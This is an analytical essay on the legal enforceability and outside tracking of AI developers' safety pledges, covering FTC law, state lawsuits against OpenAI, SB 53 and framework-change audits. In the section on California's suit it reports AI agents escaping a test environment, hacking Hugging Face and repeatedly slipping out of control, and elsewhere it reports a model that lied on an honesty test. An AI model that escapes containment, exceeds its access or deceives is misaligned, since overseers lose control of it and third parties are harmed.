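To call this deceptive, the FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. The developer might answer that it wrote the pledge for legislators and safety researchers, and that a student choosing a chatbot for homework had never heard of it. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how that group would understand it. It would therefore need to identify an audience of buyers, and business customers are the best candidates. A hospital comparing AI suppliers may well read their safety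 documents, and a developer that quotes its pledge in sales material would find it hard to deny that it wanted customers to see it.

The FTC would not have to find a customer who relied on the pledge. The 1983 policy treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. A developer could object that a pledge about biological weapons has nothing to do with whether its chatbot is safe to use. But some customers avoid companies they consider dangerous to others, and the FTC could try to prove this with a survey.

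Individuals suing under state law often have to show that a false statement cost them money. Someone who paid $20 a month for a chatbot because of its maker's pledge might sue to recover the subscription price, but few people could prove why they subscribed. A person who has never used the chatbot or seen the pledge has an even weaker claim, although a biological weapon would endanger them just as much.

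### Promises and aspirations

A court is unlikely to hold a company to the statement that it "cares deeply about safety", because nobody could say what would count as breaking it. The sentence about outside experts is much firmer, since it specifies an action and a condition. Many pledges fall between the two. If a developer promises to release models only when it judges the risks acceptable, it breaks the promise only by releasing a model that the developer itself considers too risky.

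Statements about the present, such as "We run all our experiments in a sealed environment", are the easiest to test because they are either true or false on the day someone reads them. A developer accused of breaking a promise about the future can say that it meant to keep the promise but later changed its mind. This defence is weaker against the FTC than it might be in a fraud case. The FTC charged Gateway Learning with deception for breaking its privacy promise, and did not allege that the company had planned to break it from the start.

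Developers also usually say that they expect to revise their safety frameworks, so their readers have less reason to expect every commitment to last than a Firefox user who had read "never will". But warning of revisions doesn't excuse a developer for breaking the current version, and readers could still expect the developer to tell them when it changes.

### What harm does a deletion do?

To call the deletion unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury, and deleting a pledge doesn't injure anyone by itself. The harm would come later, if the developer did something the pledge had ruled out and the model then caused damage.

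The FTC relied on a similarly indirect harm against 1Health, but the harm from a broken safety pledge would be more speculative. 1Health could have shared its customers' data immediately, whereas an untested model may be harmless, and even a dangerous one may not hurt anyone unless someone misuses it.

The best answer is the size of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts, on average, to ten deaths, which is not trivial. But the FTC would need evidence for the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and it would have to show how much of that risk came from dropping the test. Experts disagree widely about such figures.

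It would be much easier to show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, since closing an account doesn't protect anyone from a biological weapon. The developer would probably focus on the benefits of its decision. It might point to people who had gained from an earlier release, or argue that the old test no longer revealed anything useful, which could be true because a test designed for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

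### Why the rule on old data fits badly

A company can satisfy the FTC's rule on retroactive changes by keeping its old promise for data it has already collected or by asking customers for consent. Neither option suits a safety pledge, because the public gave the developer nothing that could stay under the old rules, and the developer can't seek consent from everyone a future model might harm.

The nearest equivalent to old data is a model that the developer has already released. If the developer promised to monitor that model for misuse for as long as it was available, it could keep the promise for that model and drop it for later ones, much as Unity eventually limited its fee to future versions. But many safety pledges are mainly about models that don't exist yet, and distinguishing released models from later ones doesn't help with those pledges.

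In its 2024 warning, the FTC also objected to companies that use attractive privacy commitments to "lure" users to a product and then back out when switching is difficult. This reasoning would apply more easily to safety. A business might choose a developer for its safety record and spend a year building software around its models. If the developer then abandoned its pledge, the business would be stuck with a supplier it might not otherwise have chosen. This is probably the best argument for extending the rule, but it has little precedent outside personal data. A rule extended on this basis would also protect only customers, although employees who took a job because of a pledge, or a government that accepted voluntary commitments instead of passing a law, may have relied on those promises just as heavily.

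### Breaking a pledge and deleting it

Suppose the developer posts its pledge in January, releases the untested model in March and deletes the pledge in June. From March to June, its website contains a promise it has already broken. This is the simplest kind of deception, and it resembles Gateway's rental of customer data before it edited its policy. If the developer had announced in February that it was dropping the pledge, customers reading the site in March would have known the pledge no longer applied, and the FTC would have had no false statement to challenge.

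A silent deletion in February is harder to classify. New visitors would see nothing false, but people who had read the pledge in January would still believe it. The FTC could argue that the developer misled them by omission, especially if it kept advertising its caution. The developer would reply that companies edit their websites constantly and that, unlike Gateway, it had never promised to tell anyone about changes.

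There is a good case for letting developers delete pledges. If deleting them were legally risky, lawyers would advise developers to promise nothing specific, and cautious developers would face lawsuits that competitors with no pledges avoided. But a developer gets much of the benefit of a pledge early, in goodwill, recruits and perhaps less pressure for regulation. The pledge becomes a burden later, when a test delays a product. A developer that can delete the pledge at that point keeps the early benefits without accepting the delay.

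Requiring companies to give notice of each change and a reason for it would address much of both concerns. Consumer law doesn't clearly require this, except where silence about a change misleads people.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia relied on their consumer fraud acts, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

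Most of the allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. The states say that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That claim is much closer to the problem of safety pledges. Idaho's complaint even alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

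OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the allegations may all concern earlier events. That could affect what a court orders now, but not whether OpenAI's earlier statements were false.

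The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court that agreed would impose its own safety rule, which might be stricter than anything OpenAI had promised.

Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and several other legal theories, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also wants an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*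 (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. Texas sued on October 23. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

California's suit, filed on November 16, is the most relevant to safety pledges because it concerns how OpenAI tests models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly told people that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It calls those statements misleading "to both OpenAI's customers and the public"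 and accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

These are mostly claims about existing practice, so a court can compare them with what OpenAI was doing at the time. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said that a review found nothing close to the July incident. Both statements could be accurate if the other incidents were minor, but the complaint describes some of them as similar attacks.

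California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The nuisance claim matters for bystanders because the state doesn't have to show that they read or believed anything OpenAI wrote. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those it alleges are risky. Pusateri answered that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

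These cases are recent, and the claims remain allegations, but they could become expensive. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in mid-October. In August, Meta had agreed to settle with nearly every state, and Fortune put that settlement at $18 billion. However, press accounts of the OpenAI suits describe assurances that the company allegedly failed to keep. A win for the states on that point would not settle what happens when a developer withdraws an assurance before acting against it.

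A state can also turn a pledge into an agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding 2025 agreement in which OpenAI made security commitments to California while restructuring. OpenAI could not end those commitments just by editing its website.

### Could investors sue?

AI developers are now seeking public listings, which gives investors a reason to read their safety statements too. Unlike most consumers, investors can use the share price to measure their losses. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most other public statements, they have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

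Vague pledges are as hard to enforce in securities law as in consumer law. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned over violations of its ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim and called such codes "inherently aspirational". An AI developer would probably make the same argument about a page of safety principles. The argument would be weaker against a specific promise to have outsiders test each model.

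In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. A developer that deleted its testing pledge and said nothing might therefore not be liable under that rule. If it later told investors that its safety commitments were as strong as ever, its legal risk would be much higher. The rules for registration documents are stricter, because a company can be liable for leaving out facts that the law requires it to include.

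Even a successful claim would protect investors' money rather than the public. Dropping an expensive test could raise profits, and shareholders who gain from a broken pledge have no loss to sue over. Their interests match the public's mainly when the broken pledge leads to an accident, a fine or a loss of customers.

### What California requires for safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a safety framework enforceable whether or not a customer has read it, which solves one of the main problems with consumer law. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The term covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The framework must cover ten subjects, including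 how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and protects its models from theft.

If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must prominently publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the law doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. As with terms of service, the developer makes the first decision about which changes count.

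The 30 days also run after the change, so the developer does not have to give advance notice. It could raise a risk threshold on March 1 and tell the public on March 31. If it claimed in the meantime to be following the published version, it would risk violating the same section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The section also sets no standard for a good justification, so a developer might satisfy it by writing that competitors had released similar models. The developer does not have to keep the old version online or mark what it changed, so readers may still need someone else's copy to check the explanation.

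Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company can be penalized up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement or failing to follow its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's sales, although a serious failure could involve several violations.

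A pledge outside the framework gets much less protection. The duty to publish and justify changes applies only to the framework, so a developer can generally delete a blog post without explaining why. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A false blog post about these subjects could break the law while it is online, but taking it down isn't a new statement that the ban would cover. Pledges that don't concern catastrophic risk, such as the bias commitments Anthropic removed, fall outside both rules.

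This gives developers a reason to keep new promises out of their frameworks, where promises are enforceable and they must publish a justification for removing them. A promise made in a blog post instead may get just as much attention and is much easier to withdraw.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, builds on California's law and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster. Audits could catch a developer that stops following its framework without changing the text, which a comparison of versions would miss.

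The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more precise about record-keeping. Signing is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to give each update to their framework a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why they changed it. They must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update.

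Signatories have to publish only a summarised version of the framework and its updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office may therefore have a detailed record of a change that the public can see only in outline. California's rule is less strict about versions, but it requires developers to publish the modified framework itself and describe any redactions.

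| Law or code | Document covered | Does a deleted web page, blog post or voluntary commitment escape? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The published framework on catastrophic risk | Yes, unless it is part of the framework. The ban on misleading statements applies while it is online |
| New York's RAISE Act | The published safety framework | Probably, if it is separate from the framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers' safety practices, with audits from 2028 | Probably, unless it falls within what the auditor checks |
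| EU code of practice | The signatory's safety and security framework | Yes, unless it is part of the framework |

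## How could edits to AI safety pledges be checked?

A developer can usually delete a pledge that isn't in its safety framework without breaking any of these laws, so outsiders have to catch the deletion, and the disputes over terms of service suggest how. A checker would list every page that carries a pledge, save independent dated copies and compare them automatically. A person would then judge whether each change was material and look for it in the developer's changelog and announcement. Finally, the checker would ask the developer about the change and separately investigate the developer's conduct.

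### Finding and saving the text

Companies make promises in unexpected places, as Mozilla did in its FAQ, and AI developers' pledges are at least as scattered. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies with published safety policies, which is a good start for a list of pledges to check. But developers also make promises in blog posts and on web pages. Anthropic's commitments page alone listed 72 promises when it launched, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

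The list should include any page that another document relies on. In April 2025, Anthropic (2025) answered questions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, about how it identifies AI risks. Its answers referred readers to its transparency hub, the part of its website that holds the commitments page. If Anthropic then edited the hub, someone who had saved only those answers would no longer have the information they relied on.

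Checkers also need their own copies of each version, because a company can delete its archive, as Unity did. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of twelve developers' safety frameworks, reports that the changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, describes four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three. Readers therefore can't check the changelog against the earlier texts.

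Zhu stored each framework with its source and a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer match the hash. But a hash can't show that the copy was accurate when it was saved, so a second copy at the Internet Archive is still useful.

Software should compare the whole text at every check, because dates and version numbers are unreliable. Zoom's terms showed the problem with dates, and Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a framework file with different text but kept the same web address or version label. Two of these replacements were material.

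Some of the tools already exist. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers the policies of 59 AI platforms, including safety frameworks. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) has announced a system that automatically detects and archives new versions of companies' policy documents.

### Judging the change

A person has to decide which changes to a safety pledge matter, as with terms of service. ConductAtlas recently labeled as "high" an update to xAI's terms whose summary begins with a change of company name. That label may be right if a different company is now making the promises, but a person has to check whether it is.

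Zhu counts a change as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what happens as a result

Suppose a developer changes "We will have outsiders test every new model" to "We may have outsiders test our most capable models." The new pledge makes testing optional and applies to fewer models, even if the developer calls the edit a simplification.

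Real edits can be just as small. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with the rates of 2020–2024. It later replaced the number and the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new threshold leaves much more to Google's judgement, because outsiders no longer have a number they could try to test it against.

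Before calling a change silent, a checker should read everything the developer published about it. Lovely missed one such document in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, having published capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the tests for warning signs that it had also promised. Lovely wrote that Anthropic's version history did not flag that it had weakened the promise, then corrected the article because a redline (a marked-up copy showing every addition and deletion) linked from the same page did discuss the change.

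A developer's own list of changes can also be incomplete. After OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the blogger thezvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the appendix that listed the changes. Zhu later found 42 material changes, while OpenAI had listed twelve. OpenAI's list left out the change that made a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" discretionary.

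Developers often seem to explain their edits incompletely. Zhu examined 392 material changes in eight revisions for which developers had published some explanation. Readers could clearly identify only 36% of the changes from those explanations. Developers described another 34% in general terms, for instance by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without naming the requirements. They left out the remaining 30%. Readers were also less likely to learn of weakened commitments than of strengthened ones.

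These figures need some caution because Anthropic's Claude models helped Zhu classify the changes, including changes to Anthropic's own framework, and no other person checked the work independently. In a test sample, other Claude models disagreed with Zhu about a quarter of the time over whether a developer had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether the developer had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure for unmentioned changes is more reliable than the split between fully and partly announced ones. The 30% figure may also be too low, because it leaves out four revisions by xAI, which published no explanation for any of them. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as unmentioned would raise it to 43%.

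### Asking the company and checking its conduct

Asking the developer about an edit gives it a chance to correct an error and puts its answer on the record. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, offers a good model. In December 2024 it wrote to Amazon about the company's voluntary AI commitments, gave Amazon about a month to respond and later published the correspondence.

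Checking a pledge may require asking a company more than one question. In February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google's spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and then, after a follow-up question, that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That inference required a dated record of Google's answers.

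Developers' conduct has to be checked separately, because comparing versions of a pledge will not reveal that a developer broke it without editing it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

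Conversely, a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it tells the public, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

Outsiders can test some conduct directly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked which requests AI models refused on more than 400 social issues. They could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. But this method works only for behaviour that users can see. It wouldn't show whether a developer had tested, before release, if a model could help someone make biological weapons. To check that, outsiders need documents, auditors or employees willing to talk.

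### What does Watchtower do?

The Midas Project already does much of this work through Watchtower, an online dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. According to Zhu, its log includes edits the companies did not announce.

Most of the recent findings Gallagher describes about OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic concern the companies' conduct. The dispute with OpenAI was over what its framework meant. OpenAI had classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which Gallagher thinks should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A saved copy can establish the framework's wording on the day of the release, but it can't settle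 how that wording should be interpreted.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anyone tracking only the legally required document would have missed this change.

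Watchtower is more useful for finding edits to investigate than for producing statistics. Gallagher doesn't explain how often it saves pages or how it chooses them, and Zhu notes that it has no defined measure of silent change and reports no reliability tests. The Midas Project also campaigns for responsible AI development, so a developer may question its judgement of which edits matter. The best protection against bias is to publish the old and new wording together so that readers can judge the edits.

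### Weakened pledges and silent edits

The most prominent recent criticism of safety pledges was mainly about changes that developers had made openly. It came from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

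The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared specified danger limits. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades as opinions, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the published frameworks.

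The same openness makes the index weak evidence of silent editing. Anthropic published its new policy in February 2026 and defended it, so people could dispute its reasons. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, Anthropic argued that if it alone kept stricter commitments, it would fall behind other developers without reducing the overall risk by much.

A single revision can contain both announced and unannounced changes. In its February revision, Anthropic openly abandoned its pause commitment, but its explanation did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu found, even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

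Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions of this policy, but it didn't publish one for this revision, the largest. It did publish one for the next revision, which was much smaller and contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries made only three of them clear.

### Anthropic's missing commitments

Anthropic's transparency hub shows how the procedure works on an ordinary web page. In July 2023, Anthropic agreed to the White House commitments, along with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed them from the hub.

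Anthropic had set up a page to track its voluntary commitments, which made it an obvious page to watch for changes. The Midas Project reported on X that the page no longer included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. People of Color in Tech reported that commitments on image-based sexual abuse remained.

An archived copy of Anthropic's page lists the 2023 commitments. It is dated November 19, 2024, but describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page without updating the date. The copy could show the page just before the commitments were removed or after Anthropic restored them. A version that Anthropic dated August 28, 2025 also lists the commitments, so they were back by then.

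The deletion was material, because a hospital worried about biased software might well care whether its supplier had promised to study the problem. The archived copy still describes Anthropic's research on discriminatory outputs, but that description doesn't commit the company to continuing the research.

The change of president did not make the commitments obsolete either. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a version published two months after Anthropic signed, states that companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

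One way to check an edit is to look for an announcement of it. People of Color in Tech mentions none from Anthropic before the Midas Project's posts, and Jack Clark's reply, as quoted there, doesn't refer to one.

One way to check an edit is to ask the company about it. Clark replied on the Midas Project's thread that the removal was unintentional. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion," he wrote, adding that Anthropic was working on a fix and still followed the commitments.

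The Midas Project's report, Clark's answer and the later copy show that the commitments disappeared and came back, but not whether the deletion was an accident. The restoration is consistent with Clark's explanation, but also with the company backing down after someone noticed. The copies also can't show whether Anthropic honored the commitments while they were missing from the page.

Someone checking whether Anthropic has kept its commitments would have to take them one at a time. For the commitment to share information about risks, Anthropic cites its membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outsiders can confirm the membership more easily than what Anthropic shares there. The hub gives them little help in matching Anthropic's work to its promises. Most of its sections end with a list of related commitments, but none of those lists, in either the archived copy or the August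 version, includes the general White House commitments of 2023.

Anthropic has since improved its record-keeping. The page it updated in July 2026 links to archived copies for each half-year, but one copy every six months can miss a deletion that the company reverses within weeks. Independent daily copies would probably have caught and dated both edits.

### How far does the comparison with terms of service hold?

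Fewer people have something immediate to lose when a developer changes a safety pledge than when Etsy changes its terms. One well-placed reader can still expose an edit, as happened with Zoom, but a few specialists can't put as much pressure on a company as thousands of customers threatening to leave. Anthropic restored a list on a web page after one group complained, which required it to give up almost nothing. It had not restored its pause commitment by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged it to.

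Safety pledges involve no contract or acceptance step, so the legal comparison with terms of service is weak. But this strengthens the case for tracking edits, because the public won't get a prompt when a developer changes its safety policy, as Adobe's users eventually did when its terms changed.

Another objection is that an edit may be an improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that developers sometimes learn that an earlier commitment was badly designed. Of the existing commitments that developers materially changed, Zhu classified 75% as weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. But that figure describes the wording, not the effect on safety, because deleting a useless test also counts as a removal. If checkers treat every weakening as a betrayal, developers will have a reason to keep obsolete promises on their websites. Checkers should therefore report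 the developer's reason alongside the change and keep any verdict on the new policy separate.

Scrutiny, like legal risk, may discourage companies from making pledges, and I find this the hardest objection to dismiss. Strict pledges can also distort a developer's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

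Checkers can reduce this problem by also reporting which companies have promised little or nothing. The Future of Life Institute criticised four developers for weakening their pledges, but its reviewers still gave them the four highest grades for safety frameworks. Mistral and DeepSeek, which had published no full framework, received an F. Developers can also easily avoid the charge of silent editing by publishing a redline of their changes. Scrutiny might still deter pledges, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

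The comparison is much closer on incentives, since keeping either kind of promise can come to hurt a company's business. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports.

A web page is as easy to edit as terms of service, but a safety framework may be harder to change. Anthropic told Lovely that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and that the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process should prevent careless edits. But the board can approve a change without the public learning what it was, so outsiders still have to compare the texts.

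I think the comparison therefore holds well for detecting changes, and less well for making a company reverse them.

### Changelogs, trackers and mandatory notice

| Method | Who bears the cost | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary changelog or redline | The developer, at very little expense | Documents the developer chooses to include | The developer can leave out changes or skip a revision |
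| Outside tracker | Nonprofits, universities and volunteers | Any public page from any developer | It can't reach private documents or make anyone answer questions |
| Mandatory notice | Developers and regulators | Every document the law covers, even if the developer is reluctant | Pledges outside those documents escape, and developers may write vaguer ones |

Redlines are the easiest improvement to make, because developers already have both versions and software can mark the differences in seconds. Readers would still have to work out which differences matter, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer to remember and disclose every change. However, a developer can choose not to publish a redline when its changes most need explaining.

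Tracking safety frameworks from outside should also be manageable. Zhu found 19 labelled revisions and nine unlabelled replacements over about three years, or less than one a month. A small team could read all of them, although some would take days. Tracking every blog post and web page that contains a pledge as well would take much more work.

Mandatory notice covers developers who would never volunteer a changelog, but a developer can write the justification that SB 53 requires without listing the commitments it changed. Zhu found that readers could not clearly identify 60% of the material changes in three revisions made before the law took effect, and 67% in five made afterward. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement.

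Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this requirement, though it might not show the direction of each change. I would require both, since a list is easier to read and a redline is harder to distort. Neither would prevent a developer from openly weakening a pledge. To prevent that, Gallagher wants minimum standards that companies don't write for themselves, and cites financial auditing, where an independent body sets the accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight.
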